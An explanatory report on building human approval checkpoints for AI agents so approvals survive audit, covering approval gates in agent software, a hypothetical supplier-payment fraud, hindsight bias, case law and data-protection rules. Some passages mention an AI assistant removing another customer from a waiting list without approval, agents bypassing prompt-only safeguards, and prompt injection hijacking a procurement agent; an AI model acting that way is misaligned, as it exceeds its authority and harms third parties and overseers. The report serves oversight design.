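# Designing Human Checkpoints for AI Agents So That Decisions Withstand Later Scrutiny

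## Agents, approval queues and human checkpoints

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps with tools, such as updating a database or sending a payment. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, write software, screen job applicants and run payrolls. Where a mistake could be serious, an organisation may require a person to approve the agent's action before it takes effect. This requirement creates a human checkpoint, a point at which the agent's work cannot continue until a named person, the reviewer, decides whether and how it may. Months later, an auditor, a regulator, a court or a person harmed by the action may ask who allowed it and why. How well the organisation can answer depends largely on how it built the checkpoint.

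### What counts as an agent

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from the features that most definitions share: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real agent use, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, needed a test they could apply to millions of interactions. They counted any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The two definitions differ on how much planning an agent must do, but both require the ability to act. For example, a chatbot can draft a payment instruction for a person to send, while an agent with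 access to the company's bank interface can send the instruction itself.

A language model only produces output, so something else has to turn that output into a payment. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority to the whole. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its prompt, stores its memory, handles its credentials and gives it tools. The environment consists of the databases, accounts or machines on which the tools act. In their summary, "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes."

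Approval gates are part of the harness, so a prompt instruction telling the agent to ask before it pays is not a checkpoint. If the model disregards the instruction, the payment will still go through. IMDA, writing about the open-source assistant OpenClaw, advises organisations to enforce approval through system-level controls where they can, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its prompt.

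### High-stakes deployments

A deployment is high-stakes when the agent's actions can have large or irreversible consequences, or can affect someone's rights. A transfer of several hundred thousand dollars, for example, is large. Rejecting a job application may involve little money, but it matters a good deal to the applicant. X0PA, a recruitment-software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human recruiters and hiring managers in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Irreversibility needs more care to assess, because software may be able to undo an action but not all of its effects. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The framework adds that a change to a system may be hard to reverse when it triggers obligations outside the system, such as a contract or a sale.

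An agent's actions can harm people other than its user. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and could not reverse the removal. Losing a place on a hospital waiting list would be much more serious than losing one in a gym class.

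Irreversible actions seem to be rare in agents' work as a whole. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, the single operations that agents request, from its customers' traffic and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is rough even for its period, because Claude classified the calls, the data came from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were software engineering. It is also a poor guide to high-stakes deployments such as payment agents, which make irreversible calls all day. Anthropic could judge each call only in isolation, but a call that looks reversible, such as an edit to a supplier's bank details, can set up a later one that isn't.

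*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also tells operators to require human approval before any high-impact action, which makes sense only if some agents will be able to take one. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that IMDA describes, already has such an agent. It calculates the firm's monthly salaries, checks expense claims and pays the money out.

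### Before, during and after the action

People can oversee an agent before it acts, while it works or once it has finished. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends controls at all three stages: mandatory approval of decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing after the task. These controls differ most in what happens when the human does nothing. Under monitoring, the agent carries on unless somebody steps in, whereas at a checkpoint the work waits until somebody decides. An audit comes too late to prevent an action such as a payment, but it lets people find errors, correct those that can still be corrected and see where the system needs changing.

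Practitioners make much the same distinction by describing a human as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must decide before the agent acts. A human on the loop watches the agent work and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, the agent acts without a prior human decision or anyone watching, and at most someone examines the results later. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts a human in or on the loop in its requirements for government agencies, and asks them to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions.

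Many deployments fall somewhere between these. IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement:

- A person reviews and approves every action the agent proposes.
- Agent and person work together. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time.
- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
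- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

All but the last contain checkpoints, and they differ in how many.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That approach seems reasonable for programming, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so an interruption that comes a minute late still helps. But an interruption a minute after a bank transfer may be useless, which argues for a checkpoint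 before the transfer.

### How the software pauses for approval

Developers can now use tools with the pause built in. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for people who build agents with the company's tools, gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool that cancels orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When a user asks the agent to cancel order 123, the model produces a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and the order number. The harness checks the call against the tool's approval rule, then records an interruption instead of running the tool. LangChain, a company that publishes a framework for building agents, documents almost the same sequence. In both systems the rule can depend on the details of a call, so a developer could require approval only for payments above some amount.

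The harness then returns the state of the run, which the developer can save. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a companion guide, explains how to write this state to a file or database, including the approval decisions so far and the application's own data, so that the developer can shut the program down and resume the run later. The approval gate in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the equivalent guide from an internet-infrastructure company, can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Because the developer may change the agent during a long wait, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state so that the old run resumes under the right code.

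Next, the request has to reach a person, which is largely the builder's responsibility. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one arrangement for workflows whose reviewers are separate from the agent's users. The paused workflow issues a task token, a code that identifies the waiting step. An approval application shows the reviewer the decision to make, then sends the token back with a success or failure signal. The reviewer uses only the application, which holds the credentials. If nobody answers in time, the workflow can send the request to a second reviewer or to management, or use a safe default, which for AWS typically means blocking the operation.

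OpenAI's tools let a reviewer approve or reject a call. LangChain also lets the reviewer edit a call, for example to correct an amount before it runs, or reply directly when the tool's purpose is to ask a person a question. Once the reviewer decides, the run resumes from the saved state, and the call executes if it was approved. If it was rejected, the model receives the rejection as a message and the run continues, so the agent may propose another way to achieve the same result.

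When requests arrive faster than people can decide them, they form an approval queue. Cloudflare's example for expense claims lists pending approvals, sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours and times out after seven days. An end-of-queue approval, in which reviewers see items only after the agent has finished all its work, is a weak form of checkpoint.

The mechanism provides little more than a pause. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to resolve it. For some tools, code decides without pausing, and a single approval can cover every later use of a tool in the same run. The sample in the guide prints "Approval required" and approves the call on the next line, without asking anyone. In Cloudflare's sample, the amount shown in the pending list is a placeholder zero, and the approver's name is whatever text the calling code supplies. These are teaching examples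 for developers to complete. If a developer leaves them incomplete, the system will pause, resume and report approvals even though nobody has reviewed the calls.

According to LangChain's documentation, a conditional approval rule runs again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires approval for the call, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.

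### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company's agent handles 600 supplier payments a day. The agent reads suppliers' emails, can update their records and prepares the payments, and each payment waits in an approval queue until a reviewer releases it. Two reviewers each spend six hours a day on the queue. One payment in 500 is wrong, an average of 1.2 a day, or six in a five-day week. A careful review takes 12 minutes, so together the reviewers have time for 60 a day. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic of a checkpoint, and a real company would use its own.

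On Monday the agent receives an email asking the company to change a supplier's bank details, and makes the change. The approval queue holds only payments, so no reviewer sees the change. On Wednesday the agent prepares a payment of $480,000 to that supplier. The approval screen correctly shows that the payee matches the supplier record, because the agent changed the record on Monday. A reviewer approves the payment. The money goes to the account named in the email, and the company cannot recover it.

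The steps in this sequence are all ordinary. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can plant instructions in emails that an agent reads (prompt injection), although a simple fraudulent request might work just as well here. The agency also describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity.

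The company will now have to account for Wednesday's approval, perhaps to its auditor or a court. To withstand that scrutiny, a checkpoint must meet three requirements. The reviewer must have authority, meaning the formal, practical and technical power to refuse, change or stop the action. The reviewer must also have context, meaning the information needed to judge the action, some of it from sources independent of the agent's account. Finally, the organisation must have a record, made at the time, of what the agent did, what the reviewer saw and decided, the reasons for the decision, and what happened next.

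## What it takes for a decision to withstand later scrutiny

A decision withstands scrutiny if a competent outsider, such as an auditor or a judge, can see months later who made it, on what information, for what reasons and with what alternatives. The outsider must also find the decision reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

In this definition, a competent outsider is someone who knows the kind of work involved, such as an auditor or an experienced accounts manager for supplier payments. The evidence available at the time includes whatever the reviewer could readily have found out, so not having looked is a poor defence. It excludes anything that came to light later, such as the discovery that a bank account belonged to a thief. The alternatives at a payment checkpoint are usually to pay, refuse, ask someone senior, or hold the payment until somebody has telephoned the supplier.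 "Reasonable" leaves room for disagreement, so one competent reviewer might release a payment that another would hold, and both decisions could withstand scrutiny.

A correct decision can fail this test. In the invented company, one payment in 500 is wrong, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time. An auditor who sees a long run of correct approvals therefore learns almost nothing about how the reviewer made them.

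Following a good rule is evidence that a reviewer acted reasonably, but it isn't enough either, because rules have gaps. Suppose the company's policy requires a person to approve every payment. Wednesday's approval of the $480,000 payment complied, but the policy did not cover Monday's change to the supplier's bank details.

Attaching a name to a decision does not help much either. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes people who click "approve" without the time, context or expertise to evaluate the action as decoration on the loop. It adds that professionals who habitually defer to an agent may weaken their own defence when they have to explain their conduct. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for every consequential decision at an AI laboratory to have a named owner, with the evidence and any challenge preserved alongside the name.

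An outsider investigating Wednesday's payment would judge both the reviewer's decision and the company's. The reviewer approved the payment because the payee matched the supplier record, which may have been reasonable if the reviewer couldn't access the change history. The company's choices look harder to defend, because it chose to leave changes of bank details out of the approval queue and gave its reviewers ten times as many payments as they could check carefully.

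### How knowing the outcome affects the judgement

People usually examine an approval because something went wrong, so they know the outcome, which the reviewer did not know at the time. Hindsight bias can make that outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias can lead people to judge the decision by how it turned out rather than by what the reviewer could have known.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on hindsight. Students read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each passage had four possible endings. One group read only the passage, while four other groups were each also told that a particular ending had happened, which was untrue for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been. In all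 24 comparisons, students who were told that an ending had happened gave it a higher probability than students who were told no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students who read no ending.

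Fischhoff then asked 80 students to ignore the ending and answer as they would have without it. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who did not know the ending. This resembles an investigator's task of working out how things looked to somebody else. Students who knew an ending still put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

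Replications of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success involved 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis pooling all the comparisons found a small effect of 0.12. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the failures mainly cast doubt on the size of the effect with short texts about remote events. An organisation should expect some hindsight bias in its investigators, but should not treat 10.8 points as a measure of it.

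The standard experiments on outcome bias are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of those who have it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Because the students knew the odds, hindsight about the probabilities could not easily explain the difference. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

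The students might have thought the doctor knew more than the description revealed, so Baron and Hershey ran a version with bets and told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each one. In one bet, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

This result has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The bias also appeared among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count. Most of the other participants thought outcomes should count, so a jury may well apply a different standard from the one defined here.

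Both biases are likely to work against the reviewer who released the $480,000. An investigator who knows about the theft will notice Monday's change of bank details at once, though on Wednesday it was one entry among many. Even an investigator who accepts that fraud was unlikely may judge the approval more harshly because the money is gone.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Reviewers therefore have a strong interest in preserving a record of what they knew. If the investigator can see exactly what the reviewer saw on Wednesday, and how likely fraud was given that information, the loss adds nothing to the case against the reviewer. If none of that survives, the investigator has some justification for inferring a bad decision from the loss.

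Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect, so an organisation may do better to change what its investigators see and when. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) tells case reviewers to give feedback only after considering what was known at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions before the evaluation helped reduce outcome bias. A company could also give the payment file to a second investigator without revealing what happened to the money.

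### Reasons given at the time: Chenery and Regents

Courts and professions dealt with after-the-fact review long before AI agents existed, and three of their approaches are useful models for a checkpoint.

US courts judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's officers and directors bought some of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud or secrecy, but refused to let those shares convert into stock of the new company because it believed that principles established by the courts ruled out such purchases by managers.

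The Court found that those principles did not justify the order. The Commission then defended the order on different grounds, citing its long experience of reorganisations and the power that managers hold during them. It might have been able to justify the order this way from the start, but it had not done so when it acted, so the Court sent the case back.

Appeal courts uphold a lower court's correct result even when it rests on a wrong reason, because they can supply the right legal reason themselves. They are stricter with agencies because an agency's order may depend on a policy judgement that Congress entrusted to the agency alone, and a court that supplied the missing reasons would be making that judgement itself. Kevin Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* also contrasts agency orders with legislation, which the Supreme Court regularly upholds on grounds that Congress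 never stated.

The same reasoning applies to a checkpoint. A company that requires a reviewer to judge a payment before it is sent cannot later substitute its lawyers' judgement, because the reviewer was supposed to make that judgement while the payment could still be stopped.

After the 1943 ruling, the Commission reconsidered the matter, gave new reasons and reached the same result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. Reconsidering a decision and giving new reasons is possible when an organisation can still remake the decision, for example when it has rejected a job application and the post is still open. It is not possible for a bank transfer the organisation cannot recover.

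The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) concerned a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had arrived in the United States as children without authorisation. The department decided in 2017 to end the programme, and in 2018 a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum with further reasons. The Court held that an agency may explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, but may not add new reasons to the old decision. It therefore disregarded the memorandum's new reasons and ruled against the department, which had failed to analyse all the relevant factors as required, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*.

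According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, because he thought the Nielsen memorandum reasonably explained the decision and the Court should have considered it. Eidelson (2020), who co-wrote a brief on the winning side, defends the Court's refusal to consider it in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*. This disagreement matters for checkpoints because the person who writes the later explanation is often a manager with real responsibility for the decision, as Nielsen was, rather than a lawyer looking for arguments. A manager's explanation may be sincere and persuasive, but it cannot show what the reviewer considered before approving.

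### An informed decision: Smith v. Van Gorkom

Company law focuses more on preparation than on reasons. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. While that presumption holds, a court will not second-guess a decision, even if the company lost a great deal of money as a result.

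In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had lost this protection. In 1980 they had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, well above the market price. They decided at a meeting of about two hours, after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. The court held, by three votes to two, that they were grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves of the material information reasonably available to them.

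The high price did not excuse the directors, because without a valuation they had no sound way to know whether $55 a share was enough. They also argued that they had relied on Van Gorkom's report, as Delaware law allows. The court replied that the law protects good-faith reliance but not blind reliance, and that Van Gorkom himself knew little about the agreement's terms.

A reviewer who approves a payment based on an agent's summary is in a similar position to those directors. The summary may be accurate, but the reviewer needs some reason to think so. The comparison has limits, because gross negligence is a lenient test and Delaware soon allowed companies to shield directors from damages for this kind of carelessness. Still, the case shows that a court can examine how people reached a decision without replacing their judgement with its own.

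### Notes made at the time in medicine

Doctors record what they found, what they decided and often why, either during treatment or soon after it. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council requires these records to be contemporaneous. They are mainly for whoever treats the patient next, but they also become evidence in a dispute. The US Federal Rules of Evidence let a court admit such a record if someone with knowledge made it at or near the time, as a regular practice of the organisation, unless the circumstances suggest that it is untrustworthy. A clinician who adds something later should date the addition and leave the original legible.

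One reason to prefer notes made at the time is that honest people misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had, and if they believed it had not, they remembered giving it a lower one. A reviewer who tries to recall, months after a decision, what seemed likely at the time may make the same mistake.

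A doctor can copy an old entry into a patient's notes without checking it, and a missing entry does not prove that nobody examined the patient. When the notes are in doubt, a court can weigh other evidence, including testimony. But a reviewer who has handled hundreds of similar payments since the disputed one may not remember it well enough to add anything useful.

### Four test cases

The company that pays suppliers can supply some harder cases for the definition.

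Suppose a reviewer holds a payment because something about it feels wrong, but writes nothing down. The account turns out to belong to a thief. The decision was right, but it does not withstand scrutiny because an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewer noticed something or was lucky. If the supplier had been genuine and asked why its money was late, the company would have had no answer. Experienced reviewers often spot a problem before they can explain it, but a few words, such as "bank details changed this week, not confirmed", would have been enough.

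Now suppose Wednesday's reviewer notices the new bank details and calls the supplier on a number taken from the original contract. The supplier's finance director confirms the account. The reviewer records the call and releases the $480,000, but the finance director later turns out to have been part of the fraud. The decision withstands scrutiny despite the loss. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the same view of decisions at AI laboratories. They want reviewers to check whether people disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. The company may still have to bear the loss or compensate somebody, because liability doesn't always depend on whether anyone decided badly.

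In another version, the reviewer approves the payment without comment on Wednesday. On Friday, after the theft comes to light, the reviewer writes a page explaining that the payee matched the supplier record and the amount was in line with earlier invoices. If the reviewer did check both points on Wednesday, the page is a fuller account of the original reasons, which *Regents* would permit. If the reviewer looked up the earlier invoices only on Friday, the comparison with them is a new reason and cannot support Wednesday's approval. An outsider may be unable to tell which happened unless the system logged which documents the reviewer opened. Friday's page is worth keeping as testimony under its true date, but it does not make up for the missing record.

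A complete record can describe a bad decision. Imagine a note from Wednesday that reads: "Bank details changed on Monday by email. Not confirmed by phone because payment is due today." An outsider can see who decided, on what information and why. They can also see that the reviewer could have paid a day late. Most competent outsiders would find it unreasonable to risk $480,000 to avoid that delay. The decision fails, as the Commission's order did in *Chenery*, where the reasons were clear enough for the Court to see that they did not support the result. The note is still useful to the company because it reveals a pressure to pay on time that other reviewers probably feel too.

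### Does preparing for scrutiny make decisions worse?

Reviewers who expect an investigation may start to protect themselves by making defensive decisions, which means choosing an option because it will be easy to justify, even though they believe another would be better. At a checkpoint, they might write long notes that nobody needs or refuse legitimate payments. Refusing is tempting because a disastrous approval can be traced to one person, whereas the harm from a needless refusal usually falls on someone else and rarely prompts an inquiry.

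The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania, 93% of whom said they practised defensive medicine. Ordering unnecessary tests was common, and 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding complicated patients. These are doctors' own reports, collected during a dispute over the cost of malpractice insurance, so they may overstate the problem.

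Publishing results can have a similar effect. Pennsylvania also released the death rates of individual heart surgeons' patients. In *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, Schneider and Epstein (1996) found that 63% of surveyed surgeons were less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of the same danger when they describe a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients.

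Suppose nervous reviewers at the payments company refuse 5% of payments, or 30 a day. Even if they caught every wrong payment, an average of 1.2 a day, they would also refuse almost 29 good ones. Suppliers would wait for their money, and some might stop delivering.

The objection is serious, but it is strongest against scrutiny of outcomes. The surgeons were worried about a published death rate, which could rise even after a sound decision to operate on a very sick patient. Under the standard defined here, a surgeon with good reasons to operate could defend the decision even if the patient died. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to explain themselves to others, and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. People need to know before they form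 an opinion that they will have to explain it, and the audience should be well informed, have no known preference and care about how people reached their decision rather than about a specific result.

These findings suggest some ways to limit defensive behaviour. A company can tell reviewers in advance which questions investigators will ask, and investigate some decisions that ended well so that scrutiny does not come only after losses. It can also hold refusals to the same standard as approvals by requiring reviewers to give a reason and note the likely harm from delay. None of this will work if managers punish whoever approved a payment that went wrong, because reviewers will learn more from one such punishment than from the written policy.

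The written reasons can be short. In *Chenery*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that agencies did not have to present their reasons in any particular form or with any polish. But even brief notes take time. If writing down reasons added three minutes to a 12-minute review, the two reviewers could handle 48 payments a day instead of 60. The company would then have to hire more reviewers or send fewer payments to the checkpoint. Otherwise, the reviewers would have to check less carefully to keep up.

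## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

Data-protection laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California apply extra rules when a decision about someone is made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to enable people to oversee certain AI systems. An organisation can meet the AI Act's requirement and still fall under the extra data-protection rules, because a person who is able to intervene may never do so.

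These laws mainly protect individuals, so they probably would not have governed the approval of the $480,000 payment to a supplier. A bank loan is a better example. Suppose an agent collects an applicant's documents, calculates a credit score and recommends refusal, and a loan officer confirms the recommendation about ten seconds after seeing it. The rules the bank must follow and what the applicant can demand depend partly on whether the officer really made that decision.

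### Token involvement under GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of a similarly significant effect include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

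An organisation may still make such a decision if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to health, ethnicity and other sensitive data.

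The word "solely" could have let companies avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click a button after each automated result. Under guidelines adopted in 2017 by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data-protection authorities, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in 2018. They do not bind courts, but they show how regulators are likely to judge a checkpoint.

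A reviewer who has these powers must also use them. In 2019 the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised the European guidance and its own, advising that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the regulator's view that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. It also reports that their decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Reviewers may often agree with a good system because it will usually be right, so the organisation needs other evidence of what they did.

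The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost EUR 825 million after finding that it had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Because the Dutch authority found no human involvement at all, the case offers little guidance on how much is enough.

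### When an earlier score settles the decision

A reviewer at the end of a process may have little to decide if an earlier score has already determined the outcome. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU Court of Justice considered a loan refusal that followed a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied information. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains.

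The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that had calculated the score would not owe the explanation the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

An organisation designing a checkpoint must therefore consider what its reviewers rely on. A loan officer might spend half an hour on each application, but if a poor score from an outside agency almost always leads to a refusal, the agency's scoring may still fall under Article 22. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so national courts must judge it on the facts. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to a score that an agent calculates inside the bank, because the case concerned two separate organisations. The gap in protection is smaller there, since the bank is responsible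 for both the score and the refusal.

Applicants can also ask how an automated decision came about. In February 2025 the Court ruled in another credit-scoring case (C-203/22) that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must put that claim before a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer. A general description of how the agent works would probably fall short, so a bank that cannot reconstruct what its agent did with an application will struggle to comply.

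### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

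Under the statutory test in Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation may now make significant decisions solely by automated means, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. It must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result.

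The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, explains that the regulator requires a human to be able to have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate does not meet this standard.

One of its case studies closely resembles the loan officer. A recruitment tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's score and answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The manager has the training, the information and the power to decide differently, but does not use them for the red candidates.

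The case study also shows that the test applies to each decision separately. In the same recruitment round, a successful candidate may receive careful human consideration while a rejected one receives none. Managers and psychologists may have helped set the system's scoring criteria, but that does not make up for the lack of human consideration, because they did so long before anyone applied for the job.

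Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that many were making solely automated decisions. They could not consistently show how they stopped busy managers from relying too heavily on scores. The regulator also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

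The ICO's detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a draft, dated 31 March. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the regulator planned to finalise it in the summer and that a statutory code of practice is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account where relevant.

### California's three-part definition

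California's privacy regulator defines what a human reviewer must do in its regulations on automated decisionmaking technology. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as lending, housing and employment. Technology substantially replaces human decisions when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement.

For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the agent's output, must review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who reads only the agent's recommendation would fail the second requirement whenever other relevant information exists.

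The state approved the regulations in September 2025, and the duties on businesses that use this technology for significant decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act's categories to common types of agent. It classes agents that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not a finance agent that only processes invoices and triggers payments. So the duties would cover the bank's lending agent but probably not the agent that pays suppliers, even though that one can lose $480,000 in a single transfer.

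These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include lending and recruitment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which also notes a grace period for some existing systems.

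Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank) to put in place, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

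The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as it stood after the Omnibus, lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand and monitor.** They must properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to spot anomalies and unexpected performance. A loan officer would need to know, for example, whether the agent often misreads the accounts of self-employed applicants.
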